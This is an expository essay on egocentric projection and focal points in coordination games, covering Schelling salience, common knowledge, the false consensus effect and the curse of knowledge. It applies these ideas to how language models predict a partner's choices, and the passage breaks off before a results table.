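# Egocentric projection in language models: mistaking private associations for shared focal points

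## What is a focal point, and what does it mean to mistake one's own association for one?

Egocentric projection is the error of assuming that a partner notices what stands out to oneself or shares one's private knowledge. It matters most when two parties have to coordinate without communicating, because each then has little to rely on except a guess about the other. Both people and language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, can make this error.

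Suppose two strangers must each choose one of five years (1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 or 2000). They have the same list and instructions, and each wins a prize only if both choose the same year. One player chooses 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list. Being the only one of its kind can make an option stand out, but the other player probably hasn't checked for primes. That player chooses 2000 because the other four years are close together and it is the only one that starts with a 2.

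The question comes from an experiment with people in Nottingham. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) asked language models the same question in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, and many of the models chose 1979 for this reason.

### Why the payoffs cannot settle it

The five-years task is a pure coordination game, in which the players choose separately, win only if their choices match, and don't care which year they match on. Game theory usually predicts play using the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone. Both players choosing 1978 is an equilibrium because neither gains by switching, and the same is true of the other four years. Sitzia and Zheng (2019), in *Group behaviour in tacit coordination games with focal points*, note that players who are rational in the textbook sense cannot tell such equilibria apart and can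 only choose at random. Two players choosing at random match one time in five.

The analysis can't single out an option because it considers only payoffs and ignores labels, which are all that distinguish the options here. The economist Thomas Schelling brought labels back into the analysis in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his best-known example, two people have to meet in New York City on a given day, but they haven't agreed on a place or hour and can't communicate. When Schelling posed the problem to an informal sample of people, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them chose noon.

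Schelling called such an answer a focal point, meaning an option that players converge on without communicating because each expects the others to expect it. Gneezy and Rottenstreich, in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, quote his book as saying that each player needs a clue to "what the other expects him to be expected to do". For Grand Central to be a focal point, I have to expect that it will strike you as a natural place to meet while you are trying to guess where I will go, not just find it natural myself. This makes a focal point close to common knowledge (everyone knows a thing, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on).

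Janssen (1998), in *Focal Points*, a survey of the theory, identifies imagination and logic as two ingredients in Schelling's remarks on how people find a focal point. Logic dominates when people have to match on a positive whole number. Two-fifths of Schelling's respondents wrote 1, which stands out as the smallest, though people who wrote down a number with nobody to match gave a wide variety of answers. Logic gives no reason to prefer heads or tails, but most people still say heads. Usually both ingredients are at work, and Schelling thought that logic helps "usually not until imagination has selected some clue to work on". The player who chose 1979 followed a logical rule, since "choose the only prime" has exactly one answer, just as "choose the smallest number" does. But the player had no reason to think that the stranger's imagination would select the same clue.

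In 1975 the philosopher David Gauthier tried to repair the theory from within by telling rational players to look for whatever stands out. Janssen's account of the attempt shows why this is harder than it sounds. Two people must meet at one of two London stations, Marylebone or St Pancras, and meeting is worth 5 to each. One is travelling from Leicester, and more trains run from there to St Pancras, so St Pancras stands out. Gauthier redescribed the choice as one between seeking the salient station and ignoring salience, which amounts to tossing a coin. They get 5 each if both seek the salient station but average 2.5 each if either tosses a coin, so seeking looks like the only rational plan.

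Margaret Gilbert objected that anyone who can think of seeking the salient station can also think of seeking the other one. If both players do that, they meet at Marylebone and again get 5. The two plans are then equally good, and the payoffs give the players no reason to prefer either, so they are back where they started. I read this as a strong objection to Gauthier but a weak one to Schelling, who never claimed that payoffs determine which plan players choose.

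### Three kinds of salience

Salience does little to explain coordination if the only evidence that an option is salient is that people coordinated on it. *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) distinguishes three kinds of salience. An option has primary salience for a player if it comes to mind first, and secondary salience if the player thinks it comes to the other player's mind first. A player using Schelling salience looks for a rule that would lead both players to the same option if both followed it, then chooses the option that rule picks out.

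Primary, secondary and Schelling salience may well coincide among people who share a culture. To distinguish them, experimenters ask the same question in three ways. In the pick task, which measures primary salience, people choose freely. In the guess task, which measures secondary salience, they predict another person's choice and earn money for being right. In the coordinate task, they try to match a partner who is trying to match them. No task measures Schelling salience alone, but there is evidence of it when many people in the coordinate task choose an option that few of them would have guessed.

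Gneezy and Rottenstreich cite an example from Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (2010). Dutch participants saw Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. Only 17% guessed that someone else would pick Mannheim, but 44% chose it when they had to match, presumably because it is the only city on the list that is not a capital. English participants saw Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome. Calais was the only non-capital, but 51% guessed that someone else would pick Paris, and 61% chose Paris when they had to match. Both groups coordinated fairly well, using different strategies.

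The 1994 experiment also used open questions, such as "name a mountain". Janssen reports that when participants were trying to match, two drawn at random gave the same answer with probability 0.80 for a car manufacturer, 0.79 for a mountain and 0.51 for a year. People who merely answered the questions agreed much less, so the participants who were trying to match did more than write down the first thing that came to mind. They still failed fairly often, and no question got the same answer from everyone.

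The five-years question shows the same shift. Aharon and colleagues report that most Nottingham participants who picked freely chose 1981, perhaps because of events in the city, while most of those who had to guess another person's choice said 2000.

### Measuring agreement

The figures for mountains and cars are values of the coordination index, or CI: the chance that two randomly drawn players chose the same option. Suppose *n* players choose among several options, and *m_j* of them choose option *j*. The first player drawn chose *j* with probability *m_j*/*n*. That leaves *n* − 1 players, of whom *m_j* − 1 chose *j*. Multiplying the two fractions and adding up over all the options gives

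CI = Σ *m_j*(*m_j* − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

Suppose ten players each pick one of the five years, and six pick 2000, three pick 1981 and one picks 1979. The numerator is 6×5 + 3×2 + 1×0 = 36, the denominator is 10×9 = 90, and the CI is 36/90 = 0.40.

A CI of 0.40 is more impressive with fifty options than with two. The normalised index (NCI) corrects for this by multiplying the CI by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1. Here the NCI is 5 × 0.40 = 2.0, twice the agreement expected by chance. Its maximum is 5, when everybody chooses the same year.

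Neither number depends on which option was popular. If six players had chosen 1979 and one had chosen 2000, the CI would still be 0.40. A high score therefore shows that the members of a group agreed with each other, but not whether an outsider would have agreed with them.

### The error about the partner

Uniqueness alone does not make a focal point, even when everyone can see it. Gneezy and Rottenstreich gave students sets of three names on cards, which the students shuffled so that they couldn't use position as a clue. One set held Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and the Chinese city of Tianjin. When the task was to find the item that another participant had singled out as different, 80% chose Tianjin. When the task was to match a partner's choice, 22% did. When two obscure presidents, James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce, replaced the famous ones, 64% of those trying to match chose Tianjin.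 Most students could identify the odd one out, but the famous names led many of them to choose something else. A difference in prime factors is less obvious than the difference between a president and a city, so it is unlikely to work as a focal point.

The economist Michael Bacharach's model of what players notice shows fairly precisely where the error lies. In Janssen's version, two players must choose the same block from a set of ten wooden blocks, two yellow and eight red. On close inspection, one red block has a wavy grain, while all the others have a straight grain. Everyone sees the colours. A player who has noticed the grain assigns some probability, *v*, to the other player having noticed it too. Bacharach calls this probability the availability of the clue.

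If everyone chooses by colour, the sensible choice is a yellow block, and since there are two, the players match half the time. If everyone who notices the grain chooses by grain, a player who has noticed it succeeds with probability *v*. The wavy block is therefore the better bet only when *v* is above one half. Its uniqueness helps only if the partner has noticed the grain too.

Choosing 1979 because it is prime is like choosing the block with the wavy grain, but it is a worse choice because the alternative is a single year, 2000, rather than a pair of blocks. If everyone can be relied on to see that 2000 stands apart, choosing it always succeeds, so 1979 is not the better choice for any *v* below 1.

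Egocentric projection means setting *v* too high because the clue is vivid to oneself. The vividness comes from a private association, which is a link or preference that makes an option stand out to one player but that the partner has no particular reason to share. Two number theorists who know each other's profession might succeed by both choosing 1979, and neither would be making a mistake. The definition requires no view about a language model's inner beliefs. A model meets it if its choice, or its stated prediction of the partner's choice, follows its own association when the information it has about the partner favours something else.

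Janssen argues that Bacharach's theory as a whole can make almost any choice look rational unless availability is measured independently of the choices, since one can always suppose that the player thought the clue was widely noticed. For the same reason, we also need evidence about what partners of that kind notice or choose before calling a choice egocentric.

An unusual preference is not in itself projection. Someone whose daughter was born in 1978 may well pick 1978 when choosing freely, but still choose 2000 to match a stranger. The preference becomes projection only if it leads this person to expect the stranger to pick 1978 too. Projection also differs from a model's preference for its own outputs, as when a model grading essays gives higher marks to those it wrote. That is a bias in evaluation. The grader has no partner to match, and its marks imply nothing about what anyone else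 would choose.

A failed match is also weak evidence of the error. In the group of ten above, a player who chose 2000 made the best available choice, but would still fail to match a randomly drawn partner four times in nine, because four of the other nine players chose something else. The three who chose 1981 would each match two times in nine, and whether they projected or just guessed badly depends on why they expected others to choose it.

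## How does something obvious to me differ from something commonly known?

Anyone can check that 1979 is the only prime among the five years. A player who chooses it for that reason is wrong only in expecting the partner to do the same. Several steps separate noticing something from being able to rely on a partner having noticed it too.

Suppose Ana notices the prime, and 1979 stands out to her because of it. So far this association is private. Even if Ben, in another room, also notices the prime, neither knows that the other has made the association, so Ana has no more reason than before to expect a match on 1979.

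Now suppose a friend privately tells Ana that Ben always looks for primes, then privately tells Ben the same about Ana. Each now knows that 1979 stands out to both of them, so this is mutual knowledge. But Ana doesn't know that the friend has spoken to Ben. For all she knows, Ben expects her to choose 2000 and will choose it himself to match her. If the friend had told them together, it would be common knowledge, because each would know that the other knew, each would know that the other knew that, and so on without end.

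The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the step from everyone knowing something to it being common knowledge with a class whose instructor is running late. Each student may know this but think nobody else does. When one of them says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but each student can now rely on the others knowing it too.

In symbols, let *A* be the fact that 1979 stands out to both players, and let K_Ana(*A*) be the set of possible situations in which Ana knows *A*. Then

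K¹(*A*) = K_Ana(*A*) ∩ K_Ben(*A*)

is mutual knowledge. Each higher level applies the same step to the level below, so K²(*A*) contains the situations in which both know that both know *A*. Common knowledge requires every level at once:

K*(*A*) = K¹(*A*) ∩ K²(*A*) ∩ K³(*A*) ∩ …

The philosopher David Lewis gave a full analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969). The economist Robert Aumann put it into rigorous set-theoretic form in 1976, but he was less concerned than Lewis with how people could come to have it.

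### What entitles a player to assume it

Nobody can think through infinitely many levels, but in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction of Lewis's account, nobody needs to, because a few conditions imply them all. There must be some public basis, such as the friend's announcement to both players. Each player must know that the announcement happened and be able to infer from it that the other knows this too and that 1979 stands out to both. They must also know that they share the same "rationality, inductive standards and background information". Ana can then credit Ben with every conclusion she draws from the announcement, including her conclusions about what he knows. Lewis later regretted the term "common knowledge" because these conditions don't guarantee that what people infer is true.

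The psychologists Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall asked in 1981 what evidence people use to decide what they have in common. They pointed to belonging to the same community, being in the presence of the same thing together, and what people have already said to each other. The strangers with the five years have seen the same list and can assume they both read numbers. But unless they know they share a profession such as number theory, they have no such evidence about the prime.

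The set-theoretic version has trouble representing this difference because it treats everything that follows from common knowledge as common knowledge too. If the list is common knowledge, then so is the fact that 1979 is the only prime on it, even if neither player has thought about primes. Lewis's version is more useful here because shared standards and background are a separate condition, which can fail. Egocentric projection can come from taking that condition for granted, when a player draws a conclusion from the list and assumes that anyone with the same list will draw it too.

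This mistake often does little harm in conversation, because people can correct it. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) lists overestimating what is shared as one way misunderstandings arise, and cites research in which people stopped to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes. Players in a one-shot matching game cannot correct the mistake, and they learn that they disagreed only when they fail to match, if at all.

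Whether the partner shares an association and whether the player believes so are separate questions:

| | Player believes the partner shares it | Player does not believe this |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner shares it** | Genuine focal point, if both players have good grounds for expecting it to guide the other | Lucky coincidence, if they happen to match on it |
| **Partner does not share it** | Egocentric projection, if the player relied on the association without good grounds | Private association that the player can set aside |

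The grounds for the belief matter as well as its truth. Two number theorists who know nothing about each other might both choose 1979, each assuming that anybody would. They belong in the top left cell, but each of them projected, and they won by luck. Conversely, if the friend misremembered and Ben has no interest in primes, Ana's belief is false, but she had a sensible reason for it and did not project.

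### Does coordination require common knowledge?

There is a simple argument that it does. Ana should choose 2000 only if she expects Ben to choose it. He will choose it only if he expects her to, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on. If the chain stops at any finite level, the last expectation seems to have no support.

Rubinstein (1989) made this worry precise in *The Electronic Mail Game*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling, Lizzi and Joanna want to have dinner where their favourite chef is working. He is at branch A with probability 0.51 and at branch B with probability 0.49. If they meet where he is, each gets 2. Anyone who goes to B alone gets −4 because of an exorbitant parking fee. Every other outcome is worth 0.

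Only Lizzi learns where the chef is. If he is at B, she emails Joanna. Joanna's computer automatically confirms receipt, Lizzi's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability ε of getting lost, so the exchange eventually stops.

If the chef is at A, Lizzi goes there. If Joanna receives nothing, the chef is probably at A, so she goes there too. Now suppose the chef is at B and Lizzi has emailed Joanna but received no confirmation. Either her email got lost, which had probability ε, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, which had probability (1 − ε)ε. Given that one of these happened, the probability that Joanna never got the email is

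ε / [ε + (1 − ε)ε] = 1 / (2 − ε),

which is slightly more than one half. In that case Joanna is going to A. If Lizzi goes to B, she therefore has a better than even chance of getting −4 and can get at most 2 otherwise, so she should expect to lose more than 1. Going to A costs her nothing.

Joanna faces the same problem if she received the first email but got no reply to her confirmation. Her confirmation was more likely lost than received, and if it was lost, Lizzi is going to A, so Joanna should go to A too. The same argument applies to every further message. After a hundred confirmations, two perfectly rational players would still go to A and miss the chef. They average 1.02 each, just as they would without email, although they could get 2 every time if the chef's location were common knowledge.

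Hardly anyone would expect real people to behave like this, and often they don't. *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017) cites several experiments with similar problems in which many people coordinate after a finite number of messages. Lederman traces the paradox to the assumption that the players' rationality is common knowledge. Without that assumption, Lizzi can reasonably think that after a few confirmations any sensible person would go to B. If she thinks Joanna will do so with probability *q*, going to B is worth 2*q* − 4(1 − *q*) to her. This is positive whenever *q* is above two-thirds, so she doesn't need certainty or infinitely many levels of it.

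Game theorists have a weaker concept for such cases, called common *p*-belief. Something is common *p*-belief when everyone believes it with probability at least *p*, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that everyone does, and so on. Monderer and Samet showed that if *p* is high enough, players in the email game can meet the chef at either branch and still be close to an equilibrium.

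Some philosophers doubt that people ever have common knowledge in the strict sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another argument by Lederman, in which Alice and Bob look at a toy sailboat with a mast 300 cm tall. The argument concludes that they lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, even though this is obvious to both of them. People judge heights only approximately, so for all Alice knows, the mast looks 299 cm tall to Bob. If it did, then for all Bob would know, it looks 298 cm tall to Alice, and after enough such steps the mast need not be taller than 100 cm. Immerman replied that the chain breaks if they can rule out some of the heights in between, for instance because they know that nobody has a mast of that size. *Contra Common Knowledge*, a post on the Alignment Forum, agrees with the sceptics and adds that common knowledge matters less than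 people usually suppose.

Even if the sceptics are right, it matters little in matching games. A wrong choice in the five-years game is no worse than any other failure to match, so a player only needs to find the option the partner is most likely to choose. Common knowledge can make a player confident about that, but so can a good estimate of how such partners behave.

### Gilbert's objection

Gilbert (1989), in *Rationality and Salience*, asked whether common knowledge that one option stands out gives players a reason to choose it.

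In Gilbert's example, a kidnapper puts two strangers, Sally and Joe, in separate cells. Each must press a red, blue, yellow or purple button. They go free if they press the same colour and die if they don't. They both hear a radio report over a loudspeaker about the President's birthday party, with red tablecloths, red jackets and red food. Red now stands out to both, and Gilbert stipulates that this is entirely out in the open.

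Sally should press red if Joe will. When she reasons as he would to predict his choice, she finds only that he should press red if she will, so neither has a reason to press red without first knowing what the other will do. The philosopher Jane Heal had argued that choosing the salient option is the only way, or at least the most reliable one, for such players to coordinate. Gilbert replies, as she did to Gauthier, that they would coordinate just as well if both pressed blue. Choosing the salient option is more reliable only if people tend to choose it, and that does not follow from red being salient.

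If the radio had instead reported that Sally and Joe both have a phobia of red and would do anything to avoid it, red would stand out even more, but each would have a strong reason to press something else.

I think Gilbert is right about the ideally rational players in the example, who have no information about how people usually behave. But real players have some, and anyone who knows that most people press red after such a broadcast has a reason to press it too. So focal points depend on habits and inclinations that don't come from reason alone.

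Gilbert suggests that a person might feel drawn to the option that stands out, suppose that others feel the same pull, and see no reason to resist it. This works well when the pull is common. But someone drawn to 1979 could go through the same steps, so successful coordination and egocentric projection may start the same way and differ only in whether others feel the pull too.

Gilbert also uses the word "projection", but for a different error. People who feel an unreasoned pull towards an option may come to believe that reason requires it. That belief could make egocentric projection worse, since a player who thinks 1979 is the logical answer has an extra reason to expect it from any intelligent partner.

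### How likely is the partner to notice?

The example of the block with the wavy grain comes from Bacharach's variable frame theory. A player's frame is the set of attributes the player thinks about, such as colour, grain or whether a number is prime. *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points* (Bacharach and Bernasconi, 1997) argues that players choose rationally within their frames, but that perception and other nonrational traits determine which frames they have. Two people given the same list may therefore in effect be playing different games.

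The blocks illustrated the trade-off the theory predicts. In experiments, Bacharach and Bernasconi found that players make it, weighing how small a class of options is against how likely that class is to be in their partner's frame.

The five-years game shows how much depends on that probability. Suppose now that partners who miss the prime don't all choose 2000. A share *v* of partners notice the prime and choose 1979. Of the rest, 60% choose 2000 and the others choose 1978, 1980 or 1981. Then

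chance of matching with 1979 = *v*

chance of matching with 2000 = 0.6(1 − *v*)

The prime is the better choice when *v* > 0.6(1 − *v*), or *v* > 0.375. If only one partner in twenty notices and uses the prime, *v* is 0.05, so choosing 1979 succeeds 5% of the time and choosing 2000 succeeds 57% of the time.

A player who estimates *v* at 0.5 when it is really 0.05 will choose 1979, expecting to match half the time, and will reduce their chance of matching by 52 percentage points. A player who estimates it at 0.3 has also overestimated it badly, but will still choose 2000 and lose nothing. Players can therefore project a good deal without it showing in their choices, though a direct question about the partner would reveal it.

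The calculation assumes that the player has thought of the alternatives. *The Doors of Perception* (Charness and Sontuoso, 2019) studies players who may not have. Given a cyan triangle, a cyan diamond and a lavender triangle, a player who attends only to colour will choose the lavender triangle as the odd one out, and a player who attends only to shape will choose the diamond. They follow the same sensible rule but fail to match. Neither can allow for the other's point of view, because each responds only to the kinds of partner they can conceive of.

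In Charness and Sontuoso's experiment, pairs of participants saw the same three coloured shapes and each earned $1.25 if they chose the same one. Before choosing, one group answered questions about how likely others were to have noticed the colours, the shapes and the order in which the objects appeared. The questions didn't hint at which attribute mattered, but this group chose the object with the odd colour significantly less often than the group that wasn't asked them. Charness and Sontuoso take this to mean that some participants realised their reason for choosing by colour was weaker than they had thought. This resembles projection, though these participants may initially have failed to think of shape at all, rather than thought of it and wrongly dismissed it.

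### Cognitive hierarchies and team reasoning

Two theories describe how a player gets from noticing options to choosing one. Cognitive hierarchy theory starts with players who don't think strategically and pick whatever has primary salience for them. Players at each higher level predict the choices of those at the levels below and choose the best response. In team reasoning, a player asks what rule would be best for the pair if both followed it, and then does their part. This is the search for what the 1994 experimenters called Schelling salience.

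The theories make different predictions when the most popular option is not the most distinctive one. In another of Gneezy and Rottenstreich's sets, Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai, 92% of students could identify Shanghai as the odd one out, but those trying to match spread their choices almost evenly, with an NCI of 0.98. All three names are famous, so popularity gave them little guidance, and most did not pick the odd one out, which would have helped them match. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, found strong support for team reasoning in one experiment and support for cognitive hierarchy theory in another, so neither theory is likely to explain every choice. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, tested a simpler alternative, in which players respond to a partner they imagine choosing at random, but the results did not fit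 it.

In a cognitive hierarchy, projection can enter at the lowest level, when a player guesses what others would pick without thinking. If Ana believes that 1979 is most people's first thought, her best response is 1979. She would expect a partner who reasons one step further, or ten, to choose 1979 too. Each extra step changes the answer in some games, but in a pure coordination game the best response to 1979 is always 1979, so further steps don't correct the original mistake.

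Team reasoning seems safer, because the player sets personal preferences aside and looks for a rule that would work for both. Sugden credits Gauthier with the important insight that a pure coordination game can be turned into a game called Hi-Lo, in which players must still match, but matching on one option pays both of them more than matching on the other. Matching on any of the five years is worth the same, but some rules for choosing a year produce matches more often than others. If both players follow "choose the year that stands apart", they are certain to match. If both follow "choose any year before 1990", they match only one time in four, so a team reasoner will prefer the first rule.

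But "choose the only prime" guarantees a match just as well, so Gilbert's problem returns, and the players now have to guess which rule, rather than which colour, their partner will think of. A team reasoner who adopts the first perfect rule they think of, without asking whether their partner would think of it too, can still end up at 1979. This mistake may be harder to notice than relying on a personal preference, because anyone who applied the rule would get the same answer.

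## When is it reasonable to predict others from oneself?

Someone who feels drawn to 1979 and expects others to feel the same is using themselves as evidence about other people. This is sometimes reasonable, since people are alike in many ways and a player may have no other information about a stranger. Psychologists and economists have argued since the 1970s about how much weight to give one's own choice.

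### The false consensus effect

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, gave 320 Stanford undergraduates one of four short stories, each ending in a choice. In one, a man outside a supermarket asks whether you like shopping there. After you praise the shop, he reveals that a crew has filmed you and asks you to sign a release letting the chain use the film in a commercial. Students given this story estimated what percentage of their peers would sign, then said what they would do themselves. Those who would sign estimated 75.6% on average, and those who would refuse estimated 57.3%.

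The other three stories showed the same pattern, and the average gap was 17 points. This is the false consensus effect, in which people who choose an option estimate it to be more common than people who reject it do. The effect is a difference between the two groups' estimates, and even the students who would have refused thought that most people would sign.

Ross and colleagues then made a real request, asking 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". The 48 who agreed estimated that 62.2% of students would agree, while the 32 who refused estimated 33.0%.

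On 32 of the 34 personal characteristics in a questionnaire, students who had the characteristic thought it was more common than students without it did. For instance, students who preferred brown bread to white estimated that 52.5% of students shared their preference, while those who preferred white estimated that only 37.4% preferred brown. The effect was weakest for everyday activities such as watching television and playing tennis, perhaps because students could see how often other people did these things.

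### One's own choice as evidence

If two groups give different estimates of the same percentage, at least one must be wrong. But the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that neither group necessarily reasoned badly, because they had different information. Each student knew their own choice, which the others didn't know.

Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, explain the argument with an urn of 100 chips, each blue or red. Every mixture is equally likely, so before anyone draws, the best estimate is that half the chips are blue. Drawing a blue chip rules out the all-red urn and makes mostly blue mixtures more likely. The probability of exactly 80 blue chips, for example, rises from 0.0099 to 0.0158. The best estimate of the blue share rises to about two-thirds, while someone who drew a red chip should estimate about one-third.

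Dawes treated a person's own choice as a draw of this kind. Let *p* be the share of people who would choose A rather than B, and suppose that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 seems equally likely beforehand. Choosing A oneself is more probable when *p* is high, so each value now gets a weight proportional to *p*, and the expected share is

∫ *p* · *p* d*p* / ∫ *p* d*p* = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3.

Someone who chose B should expect a third of others to choose A. A gap of 33 points between the estimates of people who chose A and people who chose B is therefore not an error. The average gap was 29 points for the real sandwich boards and 17 for the stories, so neither is evidence of bad reasoning. The gap for the "Repent" board alone was 40 points, which could still be reasonable if students expected their peers to act alike but didn't know which option they would choose.

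Other people's choices should shrink the gap. After seeing *n* choices, of which *k* were A, the best estimate of A's share is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Suppose both people now see 20 other choices, 8 of them A. Counting their own choice, the person who chose A has seen 9 As out of 21 and should estimate 10/23, or 43.5%. The person who chose B has seen 8 out of 21 and should estimate 9/23, or 39.1%. The gap has fallen to about 4 points because each person's own choice is now one of 21 equally weighted choices.

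The same reasoning applies to the five years. If a player thinks every way of dividing a population among them is equally likely, and their own first pick is 1979, they should expect 2/6 of people to pick 1979 and 1/6 to pick each of the other years. With no other information, choosing 1979 gives the player the best chance of matching someone who picks freely. If the player then learns that two other people from the same population picked 2000, the estimates become 3/8 for 2000 and 2/8 for 1979. A player who still expects 1979 to be more popular is projecting. Few players start out with so little information, though, because anyone who knows that most people don't check lists for prime numbers already has better evidence than their own pick.

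### When the effect is truly false

Krueger and Clement call the consensus effect "truly false" when people rely on their own response more than the statistics justify. In their first experiment, 122 students said whether they agreed with 40 statements, such as "I like poetry", and then estimated how many adults would agree with each. For each student, the researchers correlated the differences between the estimated and real percentages with the student's own answers. A positive correlation means the student overestimates support for the statements they agree with, relative to the others.

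The average correlation was 0.16, and it did not fall when the researchers warned students about the bias or showed them the right answer after every estimate. Some projection was still useful, because the estimates' weak correlation with the real percentages (0.07) almost disappeared once the researchers controlled for the students' own answers. But students with unusual views projected just as much as students with typical ones.

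In the second experiment, 97 students learned how one randomly chosen person had responded to the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly". That person's answer should have counted as much as the students' own answers, but it moved their estimates by less than 10 points, while their own answers moved them by 21.

In the third experiment, which used the sandwich boards again, students imagined meeting 20 participants who had all agreed to wear one. After those meetings, the estimates of students who would have agreed themselves and those who would have refused should have differed by about 4.5 points, but they differed by 14.9. Krueger and Clement gave other students the urn problem, and three-quarters of them still estimated that 50% of the chips were blue after drawing one blue chip. So students gave their own choice considerable weight as a sample of one, while giving a single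 chip almost none.

These students earned nothing for being accurate, and the researchers had invented the other people's choices. In *The False Consensus Effect Disappears*, the economists Engelmann and Strobel (2000) used real choices and paid participants for good estimates. In groups of 16, people made simple choices, such as taking their payment now or waiting a month for 10% more. In half the rounds, they saw the choices of four randomly selected group members before estimating those of the remaining eleven. They treated their own choice as evidence about the others, but in all five sessions they gave it less weight than it deserved, and less than they gave another person's choice.

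Engelmann and Strobel later found that the effect returns when people must do a little work to extract the evidence. In *The False Consensus Effect* (2004), 128 students in Bonn played in groups of four. Each started with 10 euros and decided whether to call a lottery that would take 2 euros from everyone in the group and give 10 to one of them at random. They then estimated how many of the twelve people in the other groups had called a lottery, and won 15 euros if they were exactly right.

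Some students learned how many lotteries their own group had called, while others learned only their own payoff and had to work out the number from that. For example, a player who had called a lottery and ended up with 16 euros could infer that there had been two lotteries, and so exactly one other caller. Every group's estimates were consistent with a false consensus effect when students had to infer the number, but when they were told it, the estimates in all but one of the groups went in the opposite direction.

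Engelmann and Strobel conclude that people fail to process information and are not especially egocentric. This explains their own results better than Krueger and Clement's, since noticing that 20 people all made the same choice takes no effort. Payment may explain the difference. In matching games, evidence about a partner is usually indirect, which favours projection.

Another cause is that people interpret the options differently. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) found larger effects for questions that left more room for interpretation. For example, two people estimating how many others like loud music may have different music in mind, and may not realise it.

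*Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) found no evidence of projection. Its 73 participants chose between two ways of dividing a payoff with a stranger, and also predicted other people's choices. Their own preferences did not correlate with the preferences they attributed to others. As a group, they expected others to mind being behind more than being ahead, but their own choices showed that they minded being ahead more. A sample of 73 could easily miss a modest correlation. But if there really was none, the participants were ignoring their own preferences, which Dawes says they should have used as evidence.

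### Knowledge that is hard to set aside

Dawes's defence applies to choices and opinions, where one's own case is a sample of the population, but not to private knowledge. Someone who knows a secret can't take that as a sign that other people know it. Yet people find it hard to set aside what they know when judging what someone less informed knows or will do, a difficulty called the curse of knowledge.

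For her 1990 doctoral thesis at Stanford, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out the rhythms of well-known songs for a listener to identify. The tappers expected listeners to identify about half of the songs, but they identified only 3 out of 120. A tapper hears the tune in their head and finds it hard to imagine hearing only the taps.

The psychologist Boaz Keysar and his colleagues found a similar failure in people following instructions. In their director task, published in 2000, a participant and a "director" sit on opposite sides of a set of shelves, and some compartments are closed on the director's side. The participant sees three candles of different sizes, but the director sees only the larger two. When the director asks for the small candle, she must mean the medium-sized one. Participants often looked at the smallest candle first and sometimes reached for it, even though they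 could see that it was hidden from her.

In a 2003 version, participants themselves hid a roll of tape in a paper bag. A director who didn't know what was in the bag then asked them to move "the tape", meaning a cassette in plain view. Most participants tried to move the bag at least once.

Epley, Keysar, Van Boven and Gilovich (2004), in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, proposed that egocentric bias arises because people start from their own view, adjust it for the differences between themselves and the other person, and stop at the first answer that seems plausible, which is usually too soon. Consistent with this, time pressure increased the bias and rewards for accuracy reduced it.

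This can go wrong between people and AI systems too. Abbaschian imagines a head of state who asks an AI assistant to write to a defence ministry, but doesn't say whether the ministry should prepare an action or carry it out, because the answer seems obvious. The assistant picks the more drastic reading, and nobody notices that the request was ambiguous.

### What can a model infer from its own answer?

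Dawes's argument holds only if one's own choice resembles a random draw from the population being predicted. People seem to respect this limit to some extent. Krueger and Clement cite an earlier experiment in which people projected too much onto the general population and their own sex, but not onto the opposite sex. Similarly, how much a language model can infer from its own answer depends on who its partner is.

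A model has strong grounds for predicting its partner's answer from its own if the partner is an exact copy with the same prompt. Both give each answer with the same probability *p_j*, so they match with probability Σ *p_j*². A model that picks 1979 nine times in ten will match its copy at least 81% of the time, even if neither reasons about the other. Choosing 1979 because it stands out is then a good strategy. A different prompt would weaken the inference.

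*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that groups made up of instances of the same model reached consensus more often than the human groups whose discussions they replayed. When the models reasoned before answering, they still largely agreed on the original task even if they couldn't see each other's answers. On a version with the same structure but different content, they agreed almost completely, mostly on wrong answers. So even if a model can predict its copies very well from its own answer, it may predict people badly.

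Different models learn from overlapping text, so they may share associations that people don't. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that different models' choices of which people to follow were highly correlated. That doesn't show that they would agree on years or cities, but many of the models that Aharon and colleagues tested did choose 1979. A model that chooses 1979 might therefore often match another of those models but rarely match someone from Nottingham.

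A model is not a member of the human population, so its own answer is not a random draw from it. A simple way to allow for this is to suppose that the answer is as informative as a random person's with probability *s*, and otherwise tells the model nothing. With two options and the same uniform prior, the model should then expect a share of

*s* · 2/3 + (1 − *s*) · 1/2 = 1/2 + *s*/6

for the option it chose. This is 67% if *s* is 1, 55% if *s* is 0.3, and 50% if *s* is 0. The right value has to come from comparing the model's answers with people's on similar questions, and it could be high for famous mountains and low for prime numbers.

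### A false consensus test on language models

Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, gave the four stories from 1977 to four leading models of the time: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral. Each model played 40 student characters, half of them Korean and half European American. As each character, it chose an option and estimated how many of the character's peers would choose each one. The table shows how many percentage points higher a model's estimate for an option was after choosing that option than after choosing the alternative. The last column shows the same difference for the Stanford students.

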